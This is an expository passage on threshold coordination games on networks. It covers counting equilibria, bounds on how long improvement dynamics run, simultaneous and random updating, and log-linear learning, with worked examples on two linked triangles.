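The two triangles have two equilibria at q = 0.3 and four at q = 0.4, where each triangle can settle on either action. Longer chains have many more. Suppose n players form a row of triangles, with one link between each triangle and the next, and no player has more than one link outside their own triangle. Each player then has at least two thirds of their neighbours inside their triangle, so at q = 0.4 each triangle can keep either action whatever the other triangles do. There are therefore at least 2^(n/3) equilibria, or 1,024 for 30 players. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes such states as combining local coordination with global diversity.

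Adam and colleagues show that the number of equilibria can vary just as widely on a ring if players may have different thresholds. If every player needs only one neighbour on 1, the two states of full agreement are the only equilibria. If every third player instead needs both neighbours on 1, the remaining players form neighbouring pairs who still need only one each. Each pair can settle on either action because its members support each other, and the player between two pairs plays 1 only if both pairs do. With n/3 pairs, the ring has at least 2^(n/3) equilibria. The potential still exists, with each player's own threshold in place of q.

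Adam and colleagues prove that counting the equilibria exactly is #P-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They start from a logical formula that lists pairs of true-or-false variables and is true if both variables in at least one pair are true. From it they build a network in which each variable corresponds to a cluster of players who must all play the same action in equilibrium.

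Each assignment of values that makes the formula true corresponds to one equilibrium. Each assignment that makes it false corresponds to eight, except that the one with every variable false corresponds to one. If the formula has v variables and s assignments make it true, the number of equilibria is

s + 8(2^v − s − 1) + 1.

Counting the equilibria would therefore give s, and computing s is known to be #P-complete. Counting equilibria remains this hard even if every player needs exactly two neighbours on 1, so the difficulty doesn't come from unequal thresholds. But it is easy on complete networks.

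### The start and the order of moves

The order of moves can decide where play stops, as the example in the first section showed. Suppose that in the same two triangles, now with q = 0.4, only C and D start on 1. Both would gain by switching to 0, since each has one neighbour on 1 and needs two to prefer 1. The other four would gain by switching to 1, since each has one neighbour on 1 and needs only one. From this start, play can reach any of the four equilibria, depending on the order of moves.

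| Order of switches | Final state | P from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| C and D to 0 | All on 0 | −1.4, −1.2, 0 |
| A and B to 1, then D to 0 | A, B, C on 1 | −1.4, −1.2, 0, 0.2 |
| E and F to 1, then C to 0 | D, E, F on 1 | −1.4, −1.2, 0, 0.2 |
| A, B, E and F to 1 | All on 1 | −1.4, −1.2, 0, 0.2, 1.4 |

P rises at every step in all four rows, so we cannot use it to predict which row play will follow. We can only use it to rule out equilibria where P is no higher than in the current state. For example, P = 0.2 when everyone but F is on 1. Play from there cannot end in either split state, where P is also 0.2, or with everyone on 0, so it must end with everyone on 1.

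In the last row, an action spreads from two of the six players to all of them. *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* (2014) studies networks in which a minority action can become the majority action, given some starting state and some order of best responses. Someone who controls only the order in which players reconsider may therefore be able to decide the result, even though players choose freely and gain each time they switch.

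Arditti and colleagues show that trying two orders is enough to check whether the order of updates matters. In the first, players who gain by switching to 1 do so until none remain, and then players who gain by switching to 0 do the same. This leads to the highest reachable equilibrium, in which everyone who plays 1 in any reachable equilibrium also plays 1. Reversing the two stages leads to the lowest. The method works because the game is supermodular, which means that a player's gain from choosing 1 never falls when others switch to 1. In the second stage of the first order, a switch to 0 therefore never makes 1 more attractive to the other players, so nobody wants to go back to 1.

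If both runs end in the same state, every other update order leads to that state too. If A, B and C start on 1 and q = 0.3, nobody wants to switch to 0, and both runs move D, E and F to 1. If C and D start on 1 and q = 0.4, one run ends with everyone on 1 and the other with everyone on 0.

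## How many switches it takes before play stops

The ascent argument alone shows only that n players stop within 2^n − 1 switches, more than a billion for 30 players. If all links matter equally, play stops after at most twice as many switches as there are links. If some links matter far more than others, play can take exponentially many switches, even though everyone wants to match.

### Counting links

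Suppose q = 1/2, so players follow the majority of their neighbours, and suppose they switch only for a strict gain. A player with d neighbours, m of whom play the other action, switches only if m is more than d/2. The switch removes m mismatched links and creates d − m new ones, so the number of mismatched links falls by 2m − d, which is at least 1. The total number of switches therefore cannot exceed the number of mismatched links at the start. Thirty players have at most 435 links, so they make at most 435 switches. In the two triangles from the earlier sections, at most two of each triangle's three links can be mismatched, so at most five of the seven links are mismatched at the start and play stops within five switches.

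Large networks can come close to the limit of order n². Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A General Stabilization Bound for Influence Propagation in Graphs*, describe networks in which majority choice lasts for almost n² switches if someone picks the order of moves to prolong play. If the order is instead picked to end play quickly, a number of switches proportional to n is enough.

Their own theorem concerns more stubborn players, who switch only if at least a fraction (1 + λ)/2 of their neighbours disagree with them. Each switch by a player with d neighbours then removes at least λd mismatches. If players could remove only the mismatches they started with, each would switch at most 1/λ times. To prolong play, the construction starts with many mismatches around players of high degree and moves them to players of low degree, who remove only a few per switch. The longest play grows roughly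 as n^(1 + f(λ)), where f falls from 1 to 0 as λ rises from 0 to 1. If players wait until 70 per cent of their neighbours disagree, the exponent is about 1.27.

For other thresholds, the potential can rise by very small steps. In the two triangles with q = 0.333, player D needs 0.999 neighbours on 1. If exactly one neighbour plays 1, D gains only 0.001 by switching. But the number of neighbours on 1 is always whole, so D would behave the same way with any requirement between 0 and 1. Adam and colleagues therefore replace each player's q_i d_i with the smallest whole number of neighbours on 1 that makes the player choose 1.

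To bound the number of switches, it is better to use the halfway point between the two whole numbers on either side of q_i d_i. Call this t_i. Every improving switch then raises the adjusted potential,

(links with both ends playing 1) − (sum of t_i x_i),

by at least 1/2. If q_i d_i is already whole, t_i can stay equal to it, and a strict gain is then at least 1. Now share t_i equally among player i's links, so that each link gets r_i = t_i/d_i, which lies between 0 and 1. A link contributes 0, −r_i, −r_j or 1 − r_i − r_j, depending on its two players' actions, and no two of these values differ by more than 1. The adjusted potential therefore varies by at most the number of links, and play stops after at most twice that many switches. In the two triangles the limit is 14, whatever thresholds the six players have. Adam and colleagues also prove a limit of order n² for simultaneous updating.

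### How often one player can switch

If nobody has more than d neighbours, there are at most nd/2 links, so players switch at most d times each on average, however large the network is. A few players could still switch much more often than that. Babichenko and Tamuz bound the number of switches by any one player. They consider games whose potential is a sum of whole-number terms between −M and M, one for each maximal clique, with no player in more than D maximal cliques. In a network without triangles, the maximal cliques are the links and D is the highest degree. Let S_r be the number of players exactly r links away from player k. On any improvement path, k switches at most

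2DM × (sum over r = 0, 1, 2, ... of (1 − 1/(2DM))^r × S_r)

times.

The proof discounts the potential by multiplying each link's term by λ^r, where λ = 1 − 1/(2DM) and r is the distance from k to the nearer end of the link. When another player i switches, the ordinary potential rises by at least 1. All of i's links are at one of two neighbouring distances from k, so their discounts differ by at most a factor of λ. Relative to the nearer links, the farther ones lose a fraction 1/(2DM) of their change. There are at most D farther links, and each changes by at most 2M, so the total loss is at most 1 and the discounted potential never falls. When k switches, the discounted potential rises by at least 1, because k's own links have no discount. The number of times k can switch is therefore at most the range of the discounted potential, which is at most the expression above.

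Babichenko and Tamuz apply this to a square grid where players want to match some neighbours and differ from others. Here M = 1, D = 4 and λ = 7/8, and at most 4r players are at distance r from player k. The sum of r(7/8)^r is 56, so the limit is 8 × 4 × 56 = 1,792 switches, whatever the size of the grid. This calculation leaves out k, who is at distance zero and adds 8 × 1 = 8, bringing the limit to 1,800.

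For majority choice, the same method gives a much smaller limit on the number of switches. Suppose the grid wraps round at its edges, so that everyone has four neighbours, and a player switches only if at least three of them disagree. Each mismatched link has weight (1/3)^r, where r is its distance from player k. A switch by another player removes at least three mismatches and creates at most one. Even if the new mismatch is closer to k, it weighs no more than three of the removed ones together, so the total weight does not rise. Each switch by k lowers the total by at least 2. There are at most 8r + 4 links at distance r, so the total starts at 12 or less, and k switches at most six times.

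No such limit holds on every network. In Babichenko and Tamuz's counterexample, the players form a binary tree of depth h, in which each player above the bottom level has two children. Everyone follows the majority, and at the start the levels alternate between the two actions. The updates come in waves:

- In wave 1, the root switches.
- In wave 2, the players at depth 1 switch, and then the root does.
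- In wave j, the players at depth j − 1 switch, then those at depth j − 2, and so on up to the root.

Each player who moves has two children on the other action and at most one other neighbour, so every switch is an improvement. After h waves the root has switched h times. Since the tree has n = 2^(h+1) − 1 players, h equals log2((n + 1)/2), which is 19 for a tree of about a million players. No order of moves can make the root switch more than h times. If each mismatched link at distance r from the root has weight (1/2)^r, the links at each distance add at most 2 to the total weight, so the total is at most 2h. Each time the root switches, it removes 2 from this total.

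The grid and the tree differ in how fast S_r grows with distance. Babichenko and Tamuz prove that if S_r is at most c(1 + 1/(4DM))^r for some constant c, the limit for one player is 8cD²M², whatever the size of the network. Any growth slower than exponential satisfies this condition, including the grid's. For a binary tree, D = 3 and M = 1, so the condition allows S_r to grow by a twelfth with each step away from k, but when k is the root, S_r doubles with each step.

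### Unequal weights

Now let each link have its own positive weight, which both players receive if they match. Everyone follows the weighted majority of their neighbours, and the potential is minus the total weight of the mismatched links. Play must still stop, but the large weights for and against a player's switch may almost balance, so the switch may raise the potential by only a tiny part of its range. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre, 2013) proves that the number of switches is at most of order 10^s n² w, where n is the number of players, w is the largest weight and the weights have at most s decimal places. This bound is polynomial in n, but it grows tenfold with each extra decimal place.

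They also construct an exponentially long path in which every weight is positive, using clusters of six players, A to F, and a controlling player Z.

| Links | Weight |
|---|---|
| A-B | 1 |
| B-C | 2 |
| C-D | 3 |
| D-E, B-F, D-F, Z-B, Z-D | 4 |

Whoever sets the order never lets E or F move, so E stays on 0 and F on 1. While Z is on 0, A in effect copies B, B copies C, C copies D and D copies Z. For example, B copies C because F's weight of 4 on action 1 cancels Z's weight of 4 on action 0, and C's weight of 2 outweighs A's weight of 1.

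Suppose A, B, C, D and Z start on 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the players move in the order A, B, A, C, B, A, D, C, B, A. Each move improves the mover's payoff. The alternating pattern passes along the chain to A, who switches to 1, 0, 1 and 0, and everyone from A to D ends on 0. If Z then switches to 1, B and D gain by switching to 1 too. Once Z returns to 0, all five are back where they started and the sequence can run again.

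Each time Z goes to 1 and back, A can therefore do so twice. If A controls a second cluster, that cluster's A can go to 1 and back four times, and each further cluster doubles the number again. The weights must shrink by a factor of more than eight from one cluster to the next, so that no cluster disturbs the one controlling it. With c clusters, there are 6c + 1 players and the path has 12 × 2^c − 14 switches. Ten clusters give 61 players and 12,274 switches. If the 80 links in that network had equal weights, majority choice would stop after at most 80 switches.

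This path depends on very unequal weights. With ten clusters, the largest is more than half a billion times the smallest. The path also depends on a carefully chosen order of moves, and Ferraioli and colleagues leave open whether play can last exponentially long when players move in rotation or at random. Papp and Wattenhofer's *Stabilization Time in Weighted Minority Processes* (2019) reports another weighted network where majority choice can take exponentially many steps if the order is chosen to prolong it. It also reports that such paths exist even if players wait for a larger majority before they switch.

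Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026) report in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* that no improvement path on a tree is longer than n(n + 1)/2 switches, whatever the weights, even if some players want to differ from their neighbours and some lean towards one action. On a star, where everyone's only neighbour is the player at the centre, a path can take on the order of n² switches. Cohen and colleagues then construct a slightly more complicated network, made of triangles that share one player. With 4m + 1 players and weights of both signs, it has a path of 10 × 2^m − 9 switches. They also prove that from every start on this network, some path ends within 3n − 1 switches, so the order of moves makes an exponential difference to how long play lasts.

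### Finding an equilibrium

If there are two actions and all weights are positive, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in at most n switches. It starts with everyone on 0 and lets players who gain by switching to 1 do so, one at a time. Because the game is supermodular, no player who has switched later gains by switching back. With a common threshold above zero, all-0 is already an equilibrium, so the method is useful only when some players prefer 1 even if everyone else plays 0. Ferraioli and colleagues observe that any player who switches in this procedure must play 1 in every equilibrium.

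From any other starting state, play stops after at most 2n switches if all upward switches come before any downward ones, the order described in the previous section. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, prove this even for networks with one-way links, where play in other orders may never stop.

This may seem to conflict with a 2011 result of Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis, who proved that finding an equilibrium of a network coordination game is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where a computer can quickly find an improving change if one exists. A problem in the class is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. No one knows a fast method for any PLS-complete problem, and most computer scientists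 doubt that one exists.

The conflict comes from two meanings of "coordination". In Cai and Daskalakis's games, the two players on a link always receive equal payoffs, but those payoffs may be higher when their actions differ. Apt and colleagues point out that the hardness proof relies on negative weights, which reward players for differing. The proof therefore does not apply to the games considered here, where both players on every link want to match.

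Games where everyone wants to differ correspond to local max-cut. This problem asks for a division of a weighted network into two sides such that moving any one player across would not increase the total weight of the links between the sides. According to *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026), the proof that local max-cut is PLS-complete also implies that from some starting states every improvement path is exponentially long, whatever order the players move in. *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010) proves that the problem remains PLS-complete when nobody has more than five neighbours.

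Allowing players to randomise does not make the wider class of games easy either. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding any equilibrium, randomised or not, is complete for the class CLS, even with two actions. CLS contains the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD, a class that includes finding fixed points of functions. Here too, links can reward players for differing.

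### Payoffs with small random errors

The exponential paths need payoffs in exact proportions. In the ten-cluster example, an error of one per cent of the largest weight would be larger than every weight from the fourth cluster onwards. Smoothed analysis studies how long a problem takes to solve when an adversary chooses the worst possible numbers and small random errors are then added to them. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why a standard method for linear programming is fast in practice.

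Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, apply smoothed analysis to the wider class of games in which links may reward players for choosing different actions. They draw every entry of every link's payoff table independently from a distribution between −1 and 1. An adversary chooses the distributions, but their density may not exceed a number φ, so each payoff is uncertain by at least about 1/φ. On a complete network with a fixed number of actions, the number of switches is then polynomial in n and φ with high probability. On an arbitrary network, they prove a quasi-polynomial bound, meaning that the exponent of n grows slowly with n. Both results hold for every starting state and every order of improving switches.

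The proof shows that a long stretch of play is unlikely to consist only of switches that raise the potential slightly. The rise from one switch is a sum of payoffs, each multiplied by 1, −1 or 0, and the probability that it lies between 0 and a small number ε is at most φε. For r switches whose sums are linearly independent, the probability that all the rises are this small is at most (φε)^r. There are many possible stretches of play, but if ε is small enough, it is unlikely that any of them has only such small rises. Every sufficiently long stretch then contains a rise of more than ε, and because the potential has a limited range, only a limited number of these rises can occur before play stops.

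The polynomial result requires random payoffs between every pair of players. *Local Max-Cut in Smoothed Polynomial Time* (Angel, Peres and colleagues, 2016) had earlier proved a polynomial limit for max-cut, also by treating missing links as links of weight zero and adding noise to them. In most social networks, most pairs have no link, so this noise changes the network by creating new links. *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* proves a polynomial limit without the extra links for max-cut on sparse networks whose highest degree grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For max-cut on general networks, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) still lists only quasi-polynomial limits.

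A polynomial limit can also be too high to be useful in practice. For games with two actions per player, Boodaghians and colleagues obtain a limit of order n^8 by reducing the game to max-cut, where n is the number of players, and for 100 players n^8 is 10^16. These results show that exponentially long play is unlikely when payoffs are imprecise, but not that play will be short.

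## What happens when several players update at once

Two linked players who start on different actions and always update together swap actions forever, as in the first section. At each swap, the player on 1 expects to gain q and the player on 0 expects to gain 1 − q, for a total of 1. The potential P stays at −q, however, because the players are still mismatched afterward. The ascent argument fails here because the rise in P equals the mover's gain only if nobody else moves at the same time.

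When a group of players switches together, P changes by

When a group of players switches at once, the potential changes by the sum of the gains each would make by switching alone, plus the number of links within the group whose ends switch in the same direction, minus the number whose ends switch in opposite directions.

For the pair, this is q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0. P can therefore fail to rise only if some neighbours switch in opposite directions. Players can safely update together if they have no links to one another or if they all switch to the same action.

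Play that cycles when all players update together may settle when they update in smaller groups. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) gives a four-player example from a class of networks where links can reward either matching or differing. Players 1 and 3 start on one action and players 2 and 4 on the other. Play cycles if all four update together, but settles if players 1 and 4 update before players 2 and 3.

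### Why no cycle has more than two states

Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved in 1981 that if influence runs equally both ways along every link, simultaneous updating ends either in an equilibrium or in a cycle of two states. They supposed that a longer cycle existed and derived a contradiction. A shorter proof uses a function of two successive states. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* gives the same result for networks of two-state neurons with symmetric connections.

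Let x be the state at one step and y the state at the next, and let n_i(x) be the number of i's neighbours who play 1 in x. Define

V(x, y) = (sum of y_i n_i(x)) − q × (sum of d_i(x_i + y_i)).

This is the potential of a doubled network, which contains a past copy and a present copy of every player. If i and j are neighbours, i's present copy is linked to j's past copy, and j's present copy is linked to i's past copy. There are no other links, so each copy of i has degree d_i.

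Now suppose that play goes from x to y and then to z. Because influence runs both ways, exchanging the two states does not change the function, so V(x, y) = V(y, x). Hence

V(y, z) − V(x, y) = V(y, z) − V(y, x) = sum of (z_i − x_i)(n_i(y) − q d_i).

Since z_i is player i's best response to y, no term in this sum is negative. If z_i differs from x_i and i is not indifferent, player i's term is positive. V therefore rises until z equals x. From then on, play alternates between x and y, or stays at an equilibrium if x and y are the same state.

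In the doubled network, the copies that held x switch to z in this step, while the copies that hold y stay fixed. No two of the switching copies are linked, so they can safely move together. So simultaneous play on the original network is an improvement path on the doubled one.

Take the two triangles of earlier sections again, with q = 0.4 and only C and D on 1 at the start. One-at-a-time updating could lead to any of four equilibria, but with simultaneous updating the path is fixed:

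| Step | Players on 1 | P | V for this state and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 1 | A, B, E, F | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | All six | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Once play is at an equilibrium, the two states are the same and V is twice P.

The proof depends on V(x, y) = V(y, x), which fails when influence runs one way. For example, the three players in the first section pass a single 1 around the table, repeating the same pattern every three steps. The players don't have to want to match, however. Adam and colleagues extend the result to links of any weight, positive or negative, as long as the weight is the same in both directions.

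An indifferent player can change action without raising V, so ties need separate treatment. If indifferent players always choose 1, or always choose 0, we can remove ties by replacing q d_i with a value halfway between two whole numbers, as in the previous section. If they keep their current action, we can give each player a very weak link to themselves. In the doubled network, this link connects each player's past and present copies, and the same proof works.

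Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues (2011), in *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks*, prove that simultaneous updating produces no cycle of more than two states when players need one number of neighbours on 1 to switch to 1 and another to stay there. This result covers a rule under which indifferent players always switch. Under the same rule, if the players on a ring of n with q = 1/2 instead move in turn round the ring, they can enter a cycle that takes n − 1 rounds to repeat.

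### Where two-state cycles come from

A network is bipartite if its players divide into two sides with links only between them, as a square grid does when coloured like a chessboard. When everyone updates at once, each side responds only to what the other side did one step earlier. The doubled network then consists of two separate copies of the original, and play can settle on a different equilibrium in each.

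Any two different equilibria of a bipartite network can therefore combine into a cycle. If one side starts with its actions from the first equilibrium and the other starts with its actions from the second, each side responds by switching to its actions from the other equilibrium, then switches back at the following step. Since all-0 and all-1 are always equilibria, every bipartite network has a cycle in which one side plays 1, the other plays 0, and everyone switches at each step.

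A network need not be bipartite to have such a cycle. Suppose two groups of three players have all nine possible links between them, plus one link inside the first group, and q = 1/2. If the first group starts on 1 and the second on 0, every player has a majority of neighbours on the other action, so they all switch actions in every round.

### How long simultaneous play takes

V also limits how long play can take to reach its equilibrium or cycle. With the halfway values, V rises by at least 1/2 at each step until then. If the original network has m links, the doubled one has 2m, so by the argument of the previous section V can vary by at most 2m. Play therefore reaches its equilibrium or cycle within 4m steps, which is 28 for the two triangles. Since n players have at most n(n − 1)/2 links, the limit is of order n² in general, but only of order n if nobody has more than a fixed number of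 neighbours.

Adam and colleagues obtain their own limit of order n² by counting mismatched links. They double the network and turn every threshold rule into a simple majority. Suppose player i has d_i neighbours and plays 1 when at least k_i of them do. They add d_i + 1 neighbours whose actions never change, with k_i of them playing 0 and the rest playing 1. Player i now has 2d_i + 1 neighbours, and a majority of them play 1 exactly when at least k_i of the original ones do. This number is odd, so there are no ties, and every switch in the doubled network removes at least one mismatched link.

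Adam and colleagues lower the limit to n steps on trees and on rings with an even number of players. To see why rings are fast, suppose each player on a ring needs at least one neighbour playing 1 in order to play 1 at the next step. A player who plays 1 then makes both neighbours play 1 at the next step, and they make that player play 1 again one step later. Adam and colleagues show that, whatever the thresholds, each player on a ring has an action that they repeat at every second step once they have played it. Each player therefore changes action at most once if we look only at every second step.

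Computing the next state is easy, but working backwards can be hard. Deciding whether any state leads to a given one in a single step is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### When each player updates with some probability

People rarely all revise their actions at the same moment. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) let each player become active independently with some probability at each step. In their main case, active players switch if more than half of their neighbours play the other action.

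If each player is active with probability p, a mismatched pair settles with probability 2p(1 − p) at each step, the chance that exactly one of them moves. The average wait is two steps when p = 1/2. It rises to about 50 steps when p = 0.01, because the players rarely move, and when p = 0.99, because they usually move together and keep swapping actions.

In larger networks, the right probability p depends on the number of neighbours. Let D be the highest degree and M the number of mismatched links at the start. Penna and Viennot show that if p is at most (1 − ε)/D for some ε between 0 and 1, the expected time to reach an equilibrium is at most of order M/(pε). With p = 1/(2D), this bound is of order DM.

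The proof shows that the expected number of mismatched links falls at every step. A player who wants to switch would reduce the number of mismatched links by at least one by moving alone. But if the players at both ends of a mismatched link switch, the link stays mismatched, although each player's calculation counts it as removed. Adding their calculations together overstates the fall by two, or one per player. A player who switches has at most D neighbours who could cause this error, and each is active with probability p. The expected fall is therefore at least p(1 − pD) for every player who wants to switch, which is at least pε.

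Players do not need to know the highest degree in the network. If each player i uses probability c/d_i, where c is a fixed fraction below one half, the expected time is still at most of order DM. If players also know how many of their mismatched neighbours want to switch, they can instead divide c by that number plus one, and the expected time is then at most of order M. Penna and Viennot give a network of n players where this extra information reduces the time from order n^(3/2) to order n.

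If p does not shrink as degrees grow, play can last exponentially long. For example, suppose there are two groups of 300 players, each player is linked to everyone in the other group, and p = 1/2. In the first group 200 players start on 1, and in the second 200 start on 0. The 200 players on 1 in the first group face a majority on 0, so they want to switch, and on average 100 of them do, leaving about 100 players on 1 and 200 on 0. The second group changes in the opposite direction, so the two groups roughly exchange positions.

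The first group keeps its majority on 1 only if fewer than 50 of its 200 players switch, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. Small deviations don't build up either, because on average they halve at each step. For general p, the share that reproduces itself in this way is 1/(2 − p). Penna and Viennot prove that with n players in each group and any fixed p, the expected time grows exponentially with n. It still grows faster than any polynomial if p shrinks like n^(−c) with c below 1/3. They leave open what happens when p lies between about 1/n and n^(−1/3).

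### Random schedules and chosen schedules

Even in this slow example, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. As in the first section, this follows because play always has a positive chance of following an improvement path to its end. At each step, the probability that only the next player on the path is active is p(1 − p)^(N − 1), where N is the total number of players.

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) prove in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* that play almost surely reaches an equilibrium on every network and for every distribution of thresholds. The result holds whether players revise one at a time or partly synchronously, when several may move at once. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, so in the partly synchronous case, who moves when must be partly random. By the argument above, it is enough that each player activates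 independently with any fixed probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

The result also holds if everyone prefers the action that fewer neighbours are using, and these games also have a potential. Ramazi and colleagues conclude that irregular networks, different thresholds and partial synchrony cannot by themselves cause endless cycling. It must involve something else, such as imitation or a mix of players who want to match their neighbours and players who want to differ from them.

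A theorem from distributed computing seems to contradict this. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every player in a game always has a single best response, and the game has two or more equilibria, then there is a starting state and a fair schedule from which play never settles. A schedule lists who updates at each step, and it is fair if every player gets infinitely many turns. The theorem applies to majority choice on any network with at least one link, if indifferent players always choose the same action.

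In the proof, a state is committed if every fair schedule from it leads to the same equilibrium. Suppose two committed states differ only in player i's action. If i alone updates, both become the same state, because i's best response does not depend on i's current action, so both are committed to the same equilibrium. Changing one player's action at a time turns all-0 into all-1. If every state along the way were committed, all-0 and all-1 would be committed to the same equilibrium, which is impossible, so some state must be uncommitted.

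Jaggard and colleagues then show that from any uncommitted state, one can give any chosen player a turn and still end in an uncommitted state. Otherwise, every update that included this player would lead to a committed state. Comparing these states as before shows that they would all lead to the same equilibrium. Every fair schedule would then lead to that equilibrium too, so the original state would have been committed, which contradicts the assumption. Repeatedly giving each player a turn in this way produces a fair schedule that never reaches an equilibrium.

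*Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011), an earlier version of this work, includes an explicit schedule of this kind. Suppose six players are all linked to one another and q = 0.1, so a player chooses 1 if at least one neighbour is on 1. Only player 1 starts on 1. Players 1 and 2 update together: player 1 sees only 0s and switches to 0, while player 2 sees a 1 and switches to 1. Then players 2 and 3 update, then 3 and 4, and so on. The single 1 passes from player to player forever, although nobody sits out more than four steps in a row. If everyone had to update at least once in any four consecutive steps, play would always settle.

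This schedule prevents settling only because it activates exactly the right pair every time. Suppose instead that each of the six players is independently active with probability 1/2 at each step. Exactly one player is still on 1 after the next step only if nobody is active, or if that player and exactly one other are, which has probability 6/64, or about 9 per cent. Otherwise, play either reaches all-0 at once or has at least two players on 1, after which it must end at all-1. The probability that there is still exactly one player on 1 after ten steps is about one in 20 billion, and the probability that this continues forever is zero. The two theorems are therefore compatible, because a schedule that prevents settling exists, but play almost surely settles under a random one.

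But random activation does not help in every game. Jaggard and colleagues describe a game with three actions and two equilibria in which almost no starting state can lead to either equilibrium, no matter which players update or when. With ten players, only 42 of the 59,049 states can lead to an equilibrium. Random activation works in coordination games because their potential guarantees an improvement path from every state to an equilibrium.

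## Noisy updating and which equilibrium lasts

Without noise, play stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. In the two triangles at q = 0.4, that can be any of four states, depending on the starting state and the order of moves. If players occasionally choose the worse action, play can leave any equilibrium. For one rule about how players make mistakes, the potential gives the exact share of time that play spends in each equilibrium.

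### Log-linear learning

Under log-linear learning, which Blume introduced, each step draws one player at random. That player picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the payoff it would bring, given what the neighbours are doing now. In the standard form action 0 pays nothing, so player i picks action 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(n_i − q d_i))).

β measures how closely players follow their best response. In the two triangles, suppose that A, B and C play 1, D, E and F play 0, and q = 0.4. D would lose 0.2 by switching to 1. At β = 0, D ignores payoffs and picks 1 half the time. At β = 10, D picks 1 about 12 per cent of the time, and at β = 50 about once in 22,000 turns. Mistakes that lose a player more are much rarer. A would lose 1.2 by switching to 0, and at β = 10 picks 0 only about once in 163,000 turns.

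### Why the potential gives the long-run distribution

Let π(x) be the long-run share of time that play spends in state x, and let y be a state that differs from x only in player i's action. Play moves from x to y if the draw picks i, which has probability 1/n, and i then picks the action in y. The share of all steps on which this happens is the flow from x to y:

π(x) × (1/n) × exp(βu_i(y)) / (exp(βu_i(x)) + exp(βu_i(y))).

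The flow from y to x has π(y) in place of π(x) and exp(βu_i(x)) in the numerator. The denominator is the same, because nobody else's action differs between the two states. The flows are therefore equal if

π(y)/π(x) = exp(β(u_i(y) − u_i(x))) = exp(β(P(y) − P(x))).

The last step uses the exact potential. It replaces a different payoff function for each player with one function for everybody, so a single distribution can balance all the flows at once:

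π(x) = exp(βP(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βP) over all states. This is the Gibbs distribution. If the flows balance between every pair of states, each state gains as much probability as it loses at every step, so the distribution stays the same. As *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* explains, no other distribution has this property, and play approaches it from every start.

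Balance also requires the game to have an exact potential. Around any closed cycle of states, the ratios π(y)/π(x) must multiply to 1, so the movers' payoff changes must sum to zero, which is Monderer and Shapley's test for an exact potential. The game with three players round a table fails this test, because each player wants to match only the person on their left. Noisy play in that game still has a long-run distribution, but the flows between some pairs of states do not balance.

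For a single link at q = 0.3, the distribution looks like this:

| State | P | Share of time at β = 1 | Share of time at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 0.4 | 37.5% | 98.0% |
| Both play 0 | 0 | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Actions differ (two states together) | −0.3 each | 37.3% | 0.2% |

The balance is easy to check at β = 10. With both players on 0, the first player switches to 1 by mistake in 1.795% × 1/2 × 4.74% of all steps, or about four in 10,000. That player corrects the mistake equally often, in 0.0894% × 1/2 × 95.3% of all steps.

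### What remains as the noise vanishes

Let M be the highest value of the potential. Dividing the top and bottom of the Gibbs formula by exp(βM) gives

π(x) = exp(−β(M − P(x))) / (sum over all states y of exp(−β(M − P(y)))).

As β grows, the term for each state with potential below M goes to zero, while the term for each state with potential M stays at 1. If k states share the highest potential, the probability of each tends to 1/k, and the probability of every other state, including any equilibrium that is only a local peak of the potential, tends to zero. The stochastically stable states, which keep positive probability in this limit, are therefore exactly the potential maximisers.

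On a connected network where all players have the same threshold, P is largest when everyone plays the risk-dominant action, as its derivation showed. Only that state lasts, unless q = 1/2. In that case all-0 and all-1 tie, and in the limit play spends half its time in each.

In the two triangles at q = 0.4, P is 1.2 higher when everyone plays 1 than in either split state. At β = 5, play therefore spends about 400 (e^6) times as long in the all-1 state as in either split state.

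The equilibrium that lasts need not be the one with the highest payoffs. For the six stag hunters, the potential Φ is 7 higher when all hunt hare than when all hunt the stag. With the original payoffs and β = 1, they spend about 1,100 (e^7) times as long all hunting hare as all hunting the stag, although each would get a higher payoff if all hunted the stag. If a hunter waiting alone for the stag received 2 instead of 0, the all-stag equilibrium would last instead.

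### When some noise remains

The limit describes players who almost never make mistakes. At a fixed β, the state with the highest potential is still the most likely single state, but it can be very rare. Suppose 1,000 players form a ring, with q = 0.3 and β = 3. Under the Gibbs distribution, an average of about 28 players choose 0, and all 1,000 choose the risk-dominant action, 1, on only about one step in a billion.

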